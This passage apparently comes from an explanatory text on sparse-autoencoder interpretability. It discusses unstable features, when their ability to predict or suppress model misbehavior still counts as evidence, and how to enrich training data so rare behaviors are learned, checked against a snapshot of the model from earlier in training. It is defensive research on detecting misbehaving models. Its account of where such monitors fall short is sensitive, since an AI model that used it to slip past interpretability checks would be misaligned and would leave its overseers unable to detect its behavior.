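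Instability should lower researchers' confidence in a feature's label, but it isn't a reason to delete the feature. If an unstable feature predicts misbehavior on new transcripts, or if suppressing it prevents the misbehavior, that evidence counts even if the feature doesn't reappear under another seed. Song and colleagues warn that even highly consistent dictionaries can yield explanations that are plausible but wrong about how the model works.

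Researchers who are concerned about a specific rare behavior can add more text related to it to the SAE's training data. A feature that fires once per million tokens fires 500 times in a training run of 500 million tokens. If the relevant text is a hundred times as common, the feature fires 50,000 times, and SAEs trained with different seeds may be more likely to learn it. But the SAE may then learn a feature for that text whether or not the model has the behavior. To check for this, researchers can train another SAE on the same text, using activations from a version of the model that lacks the behavior, such as a snapshot from earlier in training. If the same feature appears there, it reflects the text and is not evidence of the behavior.
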